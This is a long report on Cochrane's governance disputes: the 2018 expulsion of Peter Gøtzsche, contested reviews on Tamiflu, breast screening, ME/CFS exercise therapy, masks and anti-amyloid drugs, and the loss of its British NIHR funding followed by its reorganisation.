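The first result comes from Cochrane's (2018) written answers to its members in October. The 6–5 result comes from the resignation letter of the four who left, Gartlehner, Hammerstein and colleagues (2018), who called it a vote to expel. In its statement of 26 September, Cochrane (2018) called the same step a decision to serve notice. The board's description is more exact, because Offord reported at the time, in *Cochrane Collaboration Expels Cofounder, Prompts Resignations*, that Gøtzsche was still a member and had seven days to respond.

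The board voted 6–5 to expel Gøtzsche, with one trustee abstaining and Gøtzsche taking no part. He complained that a minority, "6 of the 13", had expelled him, while Medical Brief reported that six votes were enough because only 11 people voted. Six was a majority of those 11, exactly half of the 12 trustees in the room and slightly less than half of the full board of 13.

Gerald Gartlehner, David Hammerstein, Joerg Meerpohl and Nancy Santesso resigned the next day. Trustees must publicly defend the board's decisions, and the four wrote that they could not in good conscience defend this one. Cochrane's articles, the charity's governing rules, require more elected trustees than appointed ones. To restore the elected majority, two appointed trustees, Rae Lamb and Catherine Marshall, volunteered to step down. Some accounts describe all four protesters as elected, but Hammerstein seems to have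 held an appointed seat. The board later had four elected and three appointed seats to fill, which matches the departures only if he did.

The six remaining trustees voted unanimously on 25 September to end Gøtzsche's membership. Hawkes (2018), in *Cochrane board confirms dismissal of director at appeal*, wrote that all six had originally voted to remove him, but the published figures don't prove this. Five trustees had voted against removal and only four had resigned in protest, so Hawkes is right only if Lamb and Marshall were the fifth opponent and the trustee who abstained. Either way, the four protest resignations made the final result almost certain, whereas one changed vote could have saved Gøtzsche's membership if the four had stayed.

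### The arguments over the decision

The board insisted that the dispute was about Gøtzsche's behaviour, not his opinions. It had some good evidence for this. It let him go on writing Cochrane reviews, which it probably wouldn't have done if it were trying to suppress his science. Bastian adds that many others in Cochrane shared his views on the drug industry without getting into trouble. KQED's *Turmoil erupts over expulsion of vaccine critic from leading medical group* quoted the psychiatrist Allen Frances, who said Gøtzsche was free to express extreme opinions but had no right to lend them Cochrane's reputation for neutrality.

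Gøtzsche denied ever being warned about his behaviour and said every complaint had been a response to his scientific criticism. That is hard to reconcile with the promise he made in 2014, his apology in 2015 and the repeated reminders about letterhead. His use of Cochrane's name was one of the board's main complaints, and he had known about that concern for years, although he could argue that it was about his affiliation and not his conduct.

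The board's other charges are harder to check. It accused him of making serious and baseless allegations against colleagues, but kept most of the evidence confidential to protect the people involved. Jos Verbeek, who edited Cochrane's Review Group on health at work, asked for concrete examples at the annual meeting on 17 September. In *Update on expulsion of Peter Goetzsche* (Verbeek, 2018), he recalls that co-chair Martin Burton said the board was still working on that. The board gave its fullest list in October, after the expulsion. There were good reasons for confidentiality, but it meant that members of an organisation that teaches people to ask for the data had to take much of the case on trust.

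Gøtzsche gave his own explanation in the Nordic Cochrane Centre's *A moral governance crisis* (2018), an open letter he published the day after the September meeting. He wrote that head office had become authoritarian and that the board merely approved proposals it could hardly amend. He complained that Cochrane's leaders talked about "brand", "products" and "business", and that they resisted saying anything that might upset drug companies. A year earlier, he had proposed that no author of a Cochrane review should have financial ties to a company whose products the review covered, and he said the proposal had made no progress.

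Gøtzsche was right that power was moving to the centre. The board openly told members that Cochrane could no longer work as a "federation" of largely independent groups, because the trustees were responsible for everything done in the charity's name. His complaint about commerce is less convincing. Cochrane had depended on sales from the start, and the money had helped pay for software development at his own centre. Bastian points out that Gøtzsche began his campaign against Cochrane's strategy only months after those payments stopped.

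There is even less evidence that an outside funder was behind the expulsion. Demasi reports that insiders wondered whether Cochrane feared for its Gates Foundation grant after the HPV critique, which they called a "possible concern". Nothing in the published documents shows that the foundation or any company asked for Gøtzsche's removal.

The four trustees who resigned called the expulsion "disproportionate" and feared that it would damage Cochrane's reputation for open debate, but they did not say that Gøtzsche had done nothing wrong. Eleven of the twelve trustees had voted that he breached the code of conduct, so at least three of the four must have voted for that finding. One unnamed board member told Demasi that the others had been looking for a "behavioural pretext" to remove him. But no trustee voted against the finding, so the disagreement seems to have been mainly about the penalty.

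Accounts differ on whether a milder response would have worked. Verbeek (2018), *Statement of Cochrane Work Review Group Editorial Base on recent developments*, suggests the dispute was an ordinary workplace conflict that early mediation might have contained. The board replied that Gøtzsche had bypassed an existing step, in which the directors of other centres could have given advice, and that it had then followed its lawyers' recommendations. Bastian doubts that anything would have worked, because she found no sign that he would ever change course. But Verbeek also describes ending Gøtzsche's membership as the way to remove him from the board. If that was the only way to remove an elected trustee who refused to resign, the articles of association gave the board no option between asking him to resign and expelling him.

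Other members were just as divided. Garner, who had defended the HPV review, thought the board was right and blamed Gøtzsche for the mess. Verbeek wanted the remaining trustees to resign so that members could elect a new board, and warned that people in Cochrane were becoming afraid to speak. Jefferson also wanted the whole board to go. According to Healy, 26 of 31 Cochrane directors in Spain, Portugal and Latin America called for an investigation.

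In November the *Report to the Governing Board* by the co-chairs of the Cochrane Council, an elected body that represents members, described clear support for the trustees, but also worries about the fairness of the process and Cochrane's tolerance of criticism. The co-chairs could not tell which view most members held, because only a small proportion had replied. Few had taken part in the annual meeting either. Verbeek counted 250 votes from a membership of 11,080.

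Cochrane had good reason to stop Gøtzsche from using its name for his campaigns. The case for expelling him was weaker, because it relied on a policy that Cochrane had found unclear and on evidence that most members could not see. The board might have kept more of its members' trust if it had written clearer rules in 2014, when the problem first became serious, and applied them to him then.

### What happened to the Nordic centre

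The board announced that Gøtzsche had also lost his post as director of the Nordic centre. Verbeek called this absurd, because the Danish government paid for the centre and Cochrane did not employ Gøtzsche. Verbeek may well have been right about the law, but the board had more power in practice than he thought.

On 28 September Gøtzsche wrote to Cochrane that he was withdrawing the centre. The Danish health ministry, which was giving about $2.7 million a year to the centre and a linked clinical trials unit, reportedly held back the next quarterly payment until it knew whether the centre still belonged to Cochrane. The Copenhagen hospital that housed the centre then dismissed him. According to Bastian, a hospital representative said he couldn't direct a Cochrane centre after such a conflict and without being a member. Cochrane couldn't fire him itself, but his job and the government's money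 both depended on belonging to Cochrane.

Gøtzsche's standing in Denmark was already weakening before Cochrane's vote. In February 2018 medical leaders, including people at the national health board, strongly criticised his campaigning in a Danish newspaper. The ministry began its first formal evaluation of the centre around August. More than 10,000 people later signed a petition against his dismissal, but he did not get the job back. In 2019 he founded the Institute for Scientific Freedom.

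The centre stayed open after the dispute, and in June 2020 the ministry decided to link it to a research centre in Odense, according to Cochrane Denmark's *Annual Report 2025*. It moved to the University of Southern Denmark, took the name Cochrane Denmark and merged its work with the Odense centre's from January 2021. At the end of 2025 the combined centre had 21 staff, and the Danish government still funded the Cochrane part.

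The centre's researchers also continued to study company influence, so if the expulsion was meant to end that research there, it failed. In 2025 they published papers on the conflicts of interest of trial authors, editors and peer reviewers. One of these researchers is Andreas Lundh, who led the Cochrane review of industry sponsorship.

Cochrane's software was also undamaged. Staff who worked on it were still based in Copenhagen, but Cochrane had taken over the team in 2015 and held the necessary licences. If Gøtzsche had still controlled the programs that authors used to write reviews, he could have caused far more disruption by taking the centre out of Cochrane.

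### New rules for members and groups

In its October answers, Cochrane promised to make its spokesperson policy easier to follow and to write a code of conduct for members, with a procedure for dealing with breaches. It also promised to require universities and hospitals that hosted Cochrane groups to sign legally binding agreements if those groups wanted to use the Cochrane name. The board wanted the institutions to sign because a group's leader could not make such a commitment alone.

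Cochrane had always had little influence over people who spoke under its name but drew their salaries elsewhere. These binding agreements addressed that weakness by giving head office more control, which was what Gøtzsche had been fighting. Some groups had resisted such agreements before, but the board now said they would have no choice.

Sixteen people formed a group called Cochrane Members for Change and campaigned for new leadership in the December elections. Members elected four new trustees, but the campaign's organisers did not get the change of direction they wanted. On 11 December the co-chairs, Koster and Burton (2018), told the Council that they had agreed with it on three priorities: an online forum for members, the code of conduct, and the procedure for handling alleged breaches. In January 2019 the new board began its London meeting with a training session on charity governance,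 according to the agenda (Cochrane, 2019).

The board did not reopen Gøtzsche's case, and it rejected calls for all the trustees to stand for election again. But the stricter rules of 2020 went part of the way towards his proposal on authors' ties to companies.

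## How has Cochrane handled pressure over disputed reviews?

The quarrel with Gøtzsche was partly about who could speak in Cochrane's name. A harder question is who decides what a review says once its authors think they have finished. The ban on company money doesn't answer it, because a company can withhold its trials without funding anyone, and patients, specialists, journalists and Cochrane's own editors can all press for a different conclusion. Each of them did so in at least one of five disputes between 2001 and 2026. (The argument over the HPV vaccine review was a sixth.)

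### Tamiflu and the missing trials

Many governments stockpiled Tamiflu, Roche's brand of the flu drug oseltamivir, in case of a pandemic. An early Cochrane review concluded that the drug prevented complications such as pneumonia. In 2009 a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, sent Cochrane a comment on that conclusion. Tom Jefferson, who led the review, and his colleagues had based the conclusion on a single article that pooled ten company trials. Eight of the ten had never been published, and the reviewers had trusted the article without seeing the trials themselves.

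The Cochrane reviewers asked for the data, but the manufacturers would not give them full access, according to Medical News Today. The reviewers then published an update that no longer supported the claim about complications. Roche responded by pledging to release "full study reports" for the ten trials. The reviewers recorded this pledge in the protocol for their next review, *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children*. A full clinical study report is the company's own record of a trial. It can run to thousands of pages and include the trial's protocol, analysis plan and listings of individual patients, whereas the journal article may be ten pages long.

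The reviewers did not get the complete reports until 2013, after what they called a "4-year campaign" (quoted in MDedge's *Convincing evidence of benefit lacking despite stockpiling*). They put their correspondence with Roche online, and the *BMJ* publicly pressed the company. In *Multisystem failure*, Jefferson and Doshi (2014) credit the journal's open data campaign with helping them get access. GlaxoSmithKline also released its reports on a similar drug, Relenza.

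The new review appeared in April 2014 and used the internal reports of 46 trials, 20 of Tamiflu and 26 of Relenza. In adults, Tamiflu shortened symptoms by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3. The reviewers found no evidence that it kept adults out of hospital, and they thought the trials had diagnosed pneumonia too loosely to support a claim about complications. The drug caused nausea in about one adult in 28. When the reviewers reassessed Roche's trials using the full reports, they changed more than half of their earlier ratings of "low" risk of bias to "high".

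Roche rejected the review's conclusions. The company called the methods "often unclear and inappropriate" and warned of serious consequences for public health, according to Pulse's *Gold standard review casts further doubt on benefit of antivirals for flu*. Science Media Centre's *Tamiflu and Relenza for treatment and prevention of influenza* (2014), an outside check, supported the reviewers' findings that the drug shortened symptoms and that the other claims for it had weak support. Cochrane's editors published the review and stood by it. The team also put all 107 study reports online so that anyone who doubted the conclusions could check them, as Jefferson, Doshi and Heneghan announced in *Complete set of 107 full clinical study reports are made available* (2014).

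For years Roche affected Cochrane's conclusion by keeping most of its trials unpublished, without needing to influence an author or an editor. No rule about funding or authors could have stopped that. The reviewers eventually got the reports for two drugs, but it took four years, the help of a major journal and a good deal of publicity, which few volunteer teams could manage.

### Breast screening and the harms section

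In 2001 Gøtzsche and Ole Olsen, also of the Nordic Cochrane Centre, reviewed the trials of mammography, the X-ray screening of women for breast cancer. They concluded that the reliable trials did not show that screening saved lives. They also concluded that screening led to more surgery, because it finds some cancers that would never have caused trouble.

The editors of Cochrane's own Breast Cancer Group objected to that second finding and would not publish the section on surgery, so the authors took the full version to *The Lancet*, which published it in October 2001. The shorter version that Cochrane published left out the harms.

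The editors had a legitimate scientific concern. Screening finds cancers early, so a screened group will have more operations in the first years even if every one of those cancers would eventually have needed treatment. To show that some women had unnecessary surgery, reviewers need to know whether the unscreened group catches up later. That is hard to tell from many trials because they eventually offered screening to everyone. But the authors also had a strong argument. Women deciding whether to be screened need to know about the extra surgery, and the editors could have published the figures with a warning about their uncertainty.

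Cochrane included the harms of breast cancer screening in an update in 2006. The 2013 version covered seven trials with about 600,000 women, and the estimated benefit depended heavily on which trials a reader trusted. In the three trials with sound randomisation, screening cut deaths from breast cancer by 10%, but the confidence interval ran from a 21% cut to a 2% rise and so included no effect. In the other four, the cut was 25%. The reviewers settled on a 15% reduction and estimated that for every 2,000 women invited to screening over ten years, one avoids dying of breast cancer and ten are treated unnecessarily. A year earlier, a British panel chaired by Michael Marmot had used largely the same trials and estimated that three women were overdiagnosed for each death prevented.

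In 2025 Cochrane rejected an update of the review. The rejection alone doesn't prove that the editors were protecting screening programmes, since part of their job is to reject inadequate work. But Cochrane keeps only one review on each question, so the 2013 version remains its answer.

### Exercise for chronic fatigue syndrome

Patients were the main critics of Cochrane's review of exercise for chronic fatigue syndrome, also known as myalgic encephalomyelitis (ME/CFS). The illness causes long-lasting exhaustion, and many patients get worse after exertion. The review includes eight trials with 1,518 people. Cochrane's summary, *Exercise as treatment for adults with chronic fatigue syndrome*, reports that exercise "probably" reduces fatigue at the end of treatment, by 3.4 points on a 33-point scale compared with usual care or relaxation. It is very uncertain whether the benefit lasts. The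 evidence on serious side effects comes from one trial of 319 people, and its confidence interval ranges from a seventh of the risk to seven times the risk.

Critics object that everyone in these trials knew who was getting exercise, and that patients rated their own fatigue. A patient who has been told that exercise helps may give a better score without being able to do more. David Tuller adds in *Really pissed off* (The Sick Times, 2025) that some trials also measured patients objectively, with poor results that the review left out, and that most trials did not require patients to have the typical relapse after exertion. Tuller has long campaigned against the review and says so in the article. But the objection about blinding is hard to dismiss, because the reviewers themselves rated all eight trials at high risk of bias for lack of it.

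In October 2018 two Cochrane editors, David Tovey and Rachel Churchill, told the lead author, Lillebeth Larun, that they would temporarily withdraw the review so that her team could respond to a formal complaint. Kate Kelland of Reuters, who saw the emails, quoted Larun as calling the decision "disproportionate and poorly justified". Tovey denied that he was giving in to patients. Colin Blakemore, a former head of Britain's Medical Research Council, thought he was, and feared that patients would lose a treatment that might help some of them. The editors' emails give Blakemore's view some support, because they also proposed moving the topic out of Cochrane's mental health section, where its placement had offended patients. However, a complaint from campaigners can still be right about a review's methods.

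Cochrane did not go through with the withdrawal. A year later it published an amended version that put more emphasis on the limits of the evidence, and its new editor in chief, Karla Soares-Weiser, conceded that the question and methods dated from 2002. Cochrane (2019) promised a full update, starting with a new protocol, and an independent advisory group that would include patients' organisations. Hilda Bastian, a co-founder of Cochrane, led the group. According to The Sick Times, the writing team submitted a final draft of the protocol in February 2023 and then heard nothing for almost two years.

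In December 2024 Cochrane dropped the update. Its *Update on ‘Exercise therapy for chronic fatigue syndrome’* gives two reasons: too little new research and too few resources to oversee the work. The first does not fit Cochrane's promise, which was to replace the review's old question and methods, not to add new trials. The second is more believable, because Cochrane had lost much of its British funding by then, and a spokesperson told Retraction Watch (*Thousands demand withdrawal of review article recommending exercise therapy*, 2025) that the project needed far more resources than one review normally gets. Bastian disputes the second reason in *Six Months Later* (2025). She had signed a contract with Cochrane early in 2024 to take on extra work, and says a plan for finishing the update was ready for approval by the middle of that year.

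A shortage of money also cannot explain how Cochrane handled the old review. It added a note about the cancelled project and reissued the unchanged text with a new citation dated December 2024, although the authors had last searched for trials in May 2014. Cochrane told a patients' forum that it had used "operational discretion". Bastian found no other case in which Cochrane issued a new citation merely because an editorial note had changed. She also says that a few months earlier the editors had responded favourably to a note stating that the review was out of date. The advisory group protested in an open letter that Cochrane had rejected the advice to add this note, as reported in Rheumatology Republic's *Cochrane cancels chronic fatigue review five years in*.

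More than 15,000 people signed a petition asking Cochrane to withdraw the review. Cochrane refused, but amended its note on the review twice. *Some small changes for the better* (Candish, 2025) reproduces the March 2025 wording for the petitioners, and that wording gives the date of the last search. Readers can therefore see how old the review is if they open it, but not from a reference list. For example, *Invited response to viewpoint article*, published in an Australian journal for family doctors in 2026, lists the review as a 2024 work.

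Cochrane handled this case the worst of the five. Patients had enough influence to get a promise and a seat on an advisory group, but they could not make Cochrane finish the work it had promised. The outcome was also bad for the authors, because their work now carries a date that invites the charge of passing off old evidence as new.

### Masks and the editor's statement

In January 2023 Cochrane published the latest update of a review on physical ways to slow the spread of respiratory viruses, again led by Jefferson. The authors pooled six trials of mask wearing in the community and got a relative risk of 1.01 for laboratory-confirmed flu or COVID-19 (confidence interval 0.72 to 1.42). They concluded that wearing masks "probably makes little or no difference". Jefferson told an interviewer that there was "just no evidence that they make any difference", and commentators announced that masks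 don't work.

Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist who writes for *The New York Times*, criticised that reading and contacted Cochrane. In March Soares-Weiser published Cochrane's *Statement on 'Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses' review* (2023), in which she called the claim that masks don't work "inaccurate and misleading". The trials had tested whether promoting masks slowed infection, and many participants did not wear them. In the trial with the most weight, 42.3% of people in the mask group wore one, against 13.3% in the comparison group. She apologised for the wording of the plain-language summary and said Cochrane hoped to revise it and the abstract with the authors.

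A rough calculation supports her on the science. Suppose a mask halved its wearer's risk and did nothing for anyone else. With those rates of wearing, the ratio of infections between the groups would be

$$\frac{1 - 0.5 \times 0.423}{1 - 0.5 \times 0.133} \approx 0.84$$

or about 16% fewer infections in the mask group, which is well inside the review's confidence interval. A mask that worked quite well could thus have produced these results. (So could a useless one.) Jefferson's remark went further than his data allowed. "Probably makes little or no difference" is also a confident way to describe an interval that runs from 28% fewer infections to 42% more.

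The authors had a case too. Governments can recommend or require masks but can't make everyone wear them properly, so a health ministry most needs to know the effect of promoting them. The authors had already acknowledged low adherence and a high risk of bias in the abstract. The editors approved the text before publication, then criticised it in public after a newspaper took an interest. One of the authors complains of editors "throwing us under the bus" in *The Cochrane Editors’ comments*, a post on Trust the Evidence, a blog that Jefferson runs with Carl Heneghan.

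It is unclear how much the press influenced Cochrane's response. Demasi writes in *Did Cochrane sacrifice its researchers to appease critics?* that Tufekci "presumably" pressured Cochrane, but this is a guess. An article by Paul Thacker on Trust the Evidence calls the contact between Tufekci and Soares-Weiser "collusion", but asking an editor whether a widely repeated claim is true is a normal part of a journalist's work. Still, the timing suggests that publicity made a difference, because Cochrane responded within two months of publication, while patients with chronic fatigue syndrome waited years for an answer.

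In June 2024 Cochrane announced that it was no longer seeking changes to the summary or abstract, because they would not affect the review's scientific integrity. The authors left their text unchanged. Cochrane kept the 2023 statement on its website and added the decision above it, so readers now find both an apology for unclear wording and a decision to keep it. Soares-Weiser could have corrected the commentators without apologising for the summary, and should have agreed any changes with the authors before announcing that she wanted them.

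### Alzheimer's drugs and the pooled average

The most recent dispute began in April 2026 with a review of drugs that remove amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. The team, led by Francesco Nonino, a neurologist in Bologna, found 17 trials with 20,342 people. The drugs' makers paid for all of the trials. According to Cochrane's *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins*, after 18 months the drugs probably make little or no difference to memory and thinking, and may make little or no difference to the severity of dementia. Scans showed brain swelling in 119 of every 1,000 people on the drugs and 12 of every 1,000 on placebo. Most trials did not report how many people with swelling had symptoms from it. The team found no increase in deaths.

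#### The specialists' objections

Most of the critics objected to pooling results from different drugs. Applied Clinical Trials' *Cochrane Review of Anti-Amyloid Alzheimer's Drug Trials Draws Sharp Criticism From Field* (2026) counts 15 of the 17 trials as tests of drugs that had failed or left the market. The other two tested lecanemab and donanemab, which doctors can now prescribe. Tara Spires-Jones of the University of Edinburgh made the same point to Science Media Centre España. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Revisão aponta baixa eficácia de novas drogas contra Alzheimer*, the London neurologist Nick Fox wrote in *The Lancet* that an average for the whole class could hide differences between drugs. He also wrote that even a modest slowing of the disease might postpone the loss of independence.

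In July a group of specialists pointed out in *Recent Cochrane review has serious flaws* (2026) that some of the pooled drugs do not clear amyloid, and that some trials date from before doctors could use biological markers to confirm that a patient had Alzheimer's. Both points are serious because Nonino's team also assessed the theory behind the drugs. They concluded that removing amyloid does not seem to help patients, which can't be tested with drugs that leave the amyloid in place.

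Several of these critics had something at stake. Eisai, which makes lecanemab, called the review "deeply flawed", according to Newsmax's *Alzheimer's Drugs Provide No Meaningful Benefit* (2026). The Alzheimer's Association, an American charity that supports use of the drugs, asked Cochrane to withdraw the review, according to Fox News' *Alzheimer’s drugs slammed as ‘ineffective’ in major review, but critics push back*. Its chief science officer, Maria Carrillo, co-wrote the July critique, as did Christopher van Dyck, who led the report of lecanemab's main trial. Their interests don't make them wrong about pooling. The review's funding also came partly from an interested party, the office that manages drugs and devices for the Italian region of Emilia-Romagna. The region buys health care, as the NHS did when it paid for the first Cochrane centre. There is no sign that the region influenced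 the result.

#### The authors' replies

Nonino answered that a trial can find a statistically significant difference that patients would never notice. Lecanemab's own trial is a fair test of this reply because it includes no failed drugs that could lower its result. The trial scored dementia on an 18-point scale. Over 18 months, patients on placebo got worse by 1.66 points and those on lecanemab by 1.21, so the decline was 0.45 points, or 27%, smaller with the drug. France's health authority looks for a difference of about one point, according to SeniorActu's *Alzheimer : la France a refusé ces traitements miracles*, and it refused early access to both lecanemab and donanemab before the Cochrane review appeared. American and European regulators approved both drugs.

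The critics are right that the pooled average is a poor guide to the two current drugs, but even with the failed ones left out, those two would still be open to the criticism that their effect is small. The remaining disagreement is over how much benefit is worth having, and whether a gap of 0.45 after 18 months would keep growing. Nonino's team accepts that the trials were short and that six more are under way.

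One of the review's leaders also said that its results matched many doctors' clinical experience. Eisai and the Alzheimer's Association cited clinical experience too, but reached the opposite conclusion. Trials exist to settle this kind of disagreement, so neither side's appeal to experience should count for much.

Cochrane's editors have backed the review so far. The headline of Cochrane's press release, *Anti-amyloid Alzheimer’s drugs show no clinically meaningful effect*, left out the review's "probably" and "may", and the specialists asked for a correction to the press materials. Three years earlier, Soares-Weiser had criticised commentators for a similar failure to convey uncertainty about masks. Cochrane also held a public webinar, *Behind the review*, in which its deputy editor in chief questioned two of the review's authors. In July the specialists were still asking the editors for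 a formal response or a commissioned reply.

### Who can change a finished review?

Companies, patients and newspapers can pressure Cochrane, but only its editors can refuse a review, withdraw it or attach a warning. The pressure falls mainly on the central editors because they now hold most of that power.

Cochrane has also narrowed its grounds for withdrawing reviews. Until July 2019 it could withdraw a review just for being out of date, and Retraction Watch counts more than 500 withdrawals since 2009, including revised versions. Cochrane now follows the usual rule for journals, which reserves retraction for work so flawed that nobody can rely on it. Bastian says that Cochrane has withdrawn no reviews since 2020, and she agrees that the exercise review doesn't meet the new test despite its "really severe problems". The change protects authors from campaigns like the ones against Larun and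 Nonino, but it also means that a review can stay published even when it is too old to use.

Bastian reports another change, from mid-2023, that looks like a mistake. Authors now decide whether to answer criticism of their review, and the central editors no longer run the process. The Tamiflu story began with one such comment, from a reader with no institutional backing, and Jefferson took it seriously even though it showed that he had been wrong. Other authors may not, so an editor should insist on an answer.

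Instead of withdrawing a disputed review or saying nothing, Cochrane's editors can add an editorial note, which warns readers without changing the authors' text. Cochrane's policy allows a note on the "status or context" of a review. Bastian found 27 notes since that policy began. Ten had purposes outside the policy's four specific categories, and several of those ten concerned whether a review was current or sound. The editors could have used a note to say that the exercise review was out of date, with Larun's reply beside it.

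## Why did Cochrane lose its main British funding, and how did it reorganise?

Cochrane abandoned its update of the exercise review in December 2024, blaming a shortage of resources. Much of that shortage stemmed from the British government's decision to stop funding the UK Review Groups, which the groups learned of in August 2021. Nineteen groups closed when the funding ended in March 2023. Cochrane was reorganising at the same time, and in 2024 it published far fewer reviews than the year before. The cut and the reorganisation both contributed to the fall, but they overlapped, so their effects are hard to separate.

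### What the British money paid for

The National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR) and its predecessors had funded Cochrane since 1992. *Evaluation of NIHR investment in Cochrane infrastructure and systematic reviews* (Kleijnen, Alderson and colleagues, 2017) reports that NIHR committed £16 million to 21 of Cochrane's 52 Review Groups for 2015 to 2020. That is about £150,000 a year for each group, mostly for staff.

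These groups produced more than their share of Cochrane's reviews. By 2010 they had produced 2,249 of the 4,320 in the Library, or 52%, and they later produced nine of the ten most-read reviews of 2014. British guideline writers cited 415 of their reviews in 103 guidelines between 2013 and early 2016, although Kleijnen and colleagues point out that a citation doesn't prove a review influenced the advice.

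So roughly half of Cochrane's reviews depended on one funder in one country. The charity's accounts did not show this because they leave out the groups' money. *Nature* covered the loss in September 2023, and a reworded copy of its report, Blinking Robots' *Medical-evidence large Cochrane battles funding cuts and closures* (2023), puts the loss at about £4.2 million. Cochrane told *Nature* that its core income was unaffected, but this was true only of the charity itself. If the £4.2 million is a yearly figure, as seems likely, it was between a quarter and two-fifths of the £10–15 million that Cochrane's groups raised worldwide.

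### Why NIHR stopped paying

NIHR told the groups that the Department of Health and Social Care had decided to end all their funding at a break point in the current contract. Cochrane passed this on to its authors without giving a reason, and thanked the funder for the long notice. Peter Langhorne, who helped lead Cochrane's Stroke Group until 2020, said the news was a shock.

NIHR may have warned Cochrane earlier. Gøtzsche writes in *Can Cochrane's new CEO save the sinking ship?* that NIHR had already announced a major budget cut in April 2021 and criticised the scientific quality of the reviews. He thinks bureaucracy and low standards drove the funder away, and he blames Cochrane's former chief executive, Mark Wilson, for both. Gøtzsche is an old opponent of Wilson and so a poor judge of his role, but Cochrane did describe the August notice as a "confirmation", which fits an earlier announcement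 in April.

The best evidence of what the government disliked is the 2017 evaluation that its Chief Medical Officer requested. The evaluation committee was not hostile to Cochrane, and one of its six members, Paul Garner, has headed a Review Group. It judged that Cochrane's reviews were good on the whole and relatively cheap, but found wide differences between groups. In 2014 the groups listed 1,250 reviews that needed updating. Some authors complained of long delays, or said that groups had turned them away because the groups were too busy.

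The committee also doubted that the reviews were useful enough to the National Health Service (NHS). Officials need a review before they make a decision, and one that arrives a year later may be of little use. They also complained that some groups accepted only randomised trials even where none existed. By 2010, 11% of reviews from NIHR-funded groups were "empty", meaning that they found no eligible studies, compared with 6% of those from other groups. The topics the NIHR-funded groups covered may explain some of the gap, but a funder could reasonably ask why it was paying for so many empty reviews.

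Even so, the committee recommended that NIHR keep funding Cochrane. It wanted the money to depend on each group's performance. It also suggested having fewer, larger groups and spending more on incentive awards, which paid for particular reviews and had noticeably sped them up. The evaluation therefore explains why the government was dissatisfied, but not why it withdrew completely four years later.

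In May 2023 NIHR awarded £22.5 million over five years to nine other groups that review evidence. That is £4.5 million a year, slightly more than Cochrane had lost, so the government appears to have moved the money rather than saved it. Cochrane's leaders said in *Q&A Summary from September 2021 Join the Conversation Webinars* (2021) that they understood NIHR's new units would mainly carry out reviews that NIHR commissioned. Under the old arrangement, NIHR paid for a Cochrane group's staff, but the group and its volunteers largely chose the questions. The new units gave NIHR more control over the questions and probably the deadlines, which may be why it moved the funding.

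Another reason, according to Žarko Alfirević, who led Cochrane's Pregnancy and Childbirth Group until it closed, is that other researchers criticised NIHR for putting all its money for evidence synthesis into Cochrane. That was an exaggeration, because NIHR had also committed £38.5 million over five years from 2016 to teams that assess treatments for NICE, the body that writes national guidelines in England. But competition had grown. By 2019 researchers were publishing more than 80 systematic reviews of health care a day, so a funder no longer needed Cochrane to get one.

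### What closed

The 19 groups that closed produced about a third of Cochrane's reviews in 2022, or roughly 115. They included the group for pregnancy and childbirth, the field in which Cochrane began, and the group that reviewed evidence on how to organise health services.

Three people lost their jobs when the Stroke Group closed. Langhorne and his colleagues had published a review in 1993 showing that stroke patients did better in specialist hospital units. The group later kept it up to date, and hospitals around the world set up such units. Langhorne feared that important reviews would go unwritten and that patients' priorities would be lost. Cutting three salaries saves little money, but volunteers who write reviews in their spare time may not manage without someone to run searches and answer questions.

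Some UK groups found other funders or joined one of Cochrane's newer groups. The original centre in Oxford, by then called Cochrane UK, did not find a new host. Its NIHR contract, held through the Oxford hospitals trust, was due to end in March 2024. In 2023 Cochrane's chief executive, Catherine Spencer, called this "an exciting opportunity for a new institution" and invited offers to host the centre. In July the Oxford team announced that the centre would close when the contract ended. The 2017 committee had praised the centre for training NHS staff and wanted it to do more, including matching Cochrane's reviews to what the NHS needed.

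### Separating writing from editing

A month after the August notice, Cochrane's leaders presented members with a plan to replace the 52 Review Groups with eight to ten larger units. The speed suggests that they had been working on it before the cut was confirmed, and *Nature* reported that they had acted partly because they expected trouble with funding. Their other stated reasons were that having 52 groups made any change hard to carry out and that outsiders found the structure difficult to understand.

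The Governing Board approved a revised model in February 2022. Its main principle is that the people who help write a review should not decide whether to publish it. The board told the groups that this would strengthen editorial independence, give authors a simpler and more consistent experience, and bring Cochrane's practice closer to that of other journals. Group staff who had done enough of the work on a review could also be named as authors, because they would no longer be judging it.

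| Task | Before the change | In the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Helping authors with methods and searches | Review Group | Review Group or Thematic Group, if one covers the topic |
| Choosing peer reviewers | Review Group | Central Editorial Service |
| Accepting or rejecting the review | Review Group's co-ordinating editor | Central Editorial Service |
| Setting priorities for new reviews | Mainly the Review Group | Review Groups and Thematic Groups, alongside a central strategy |

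Suppose the physiotherapist who wanted to review exercise after a broken hip started again today. If a Review Group or Thematic Group covered injuries, its staff could help her plan the review. If her group had closed, she could take Cochrane's online courses, attend a monthly web clinic on methods or write to a general support address. She would then send her protocol to the Central Editorial Service, which would ask two clinical experts to comment. At least one of them would be someone Cochrane had not recommended. Other referees would check her search and methods, and a patient or carer would comment.

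The service would not help her write the protocol or answer the referees, because Cochrane thinks such help would compromise its independence. If the editors rejected the manuscript, she could appeal but could not submit a revised version. This is normal at a journal, but a Review Group might once have helped a volunteer fix a draft that had promise and serious faults. That volunteer may now have no one to ask for help.

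Cochrane also created two new kinds of group. Evidence Synthesis Units employ experienced reviewers to work on several topics for a national or regional funder. Cochrane received applications from ten countries and launched the first five units in September 2024, aiming to have ten eventually. Thematic Groups each bring together specialists, patients and researchers across a broad topic and set priorities, and most produce reviews themselves. Cochrane started with seven of these groups and added five in September 2024. According to Cochrane US, the group for maternal, newborn and child health has a hub for each of those three subjects, and others for author support, methods training and patients.

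These groups still have to find most of their own money. Cochrane hoped that the funders of the old Review Groups would pay for the new units, and promised them reviews on the questions they cared about. Funders may be more willing to pay for such reviews than for general support for volunteers. But the units could still close as 19 Review Groups just had, because a national funder can decide to spend its money elsewhere.

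### Why Cochrane kept the Review Groups

The original plan did not include Review Groups, and members objected. In the 2021 webinars they asked why Cochrane would discard the groups that had built its reputation, and what would happen to common but neglected conditions without the groups that championed them. Cochrane's leaders answered only that they hoped to find funding for all health topics.

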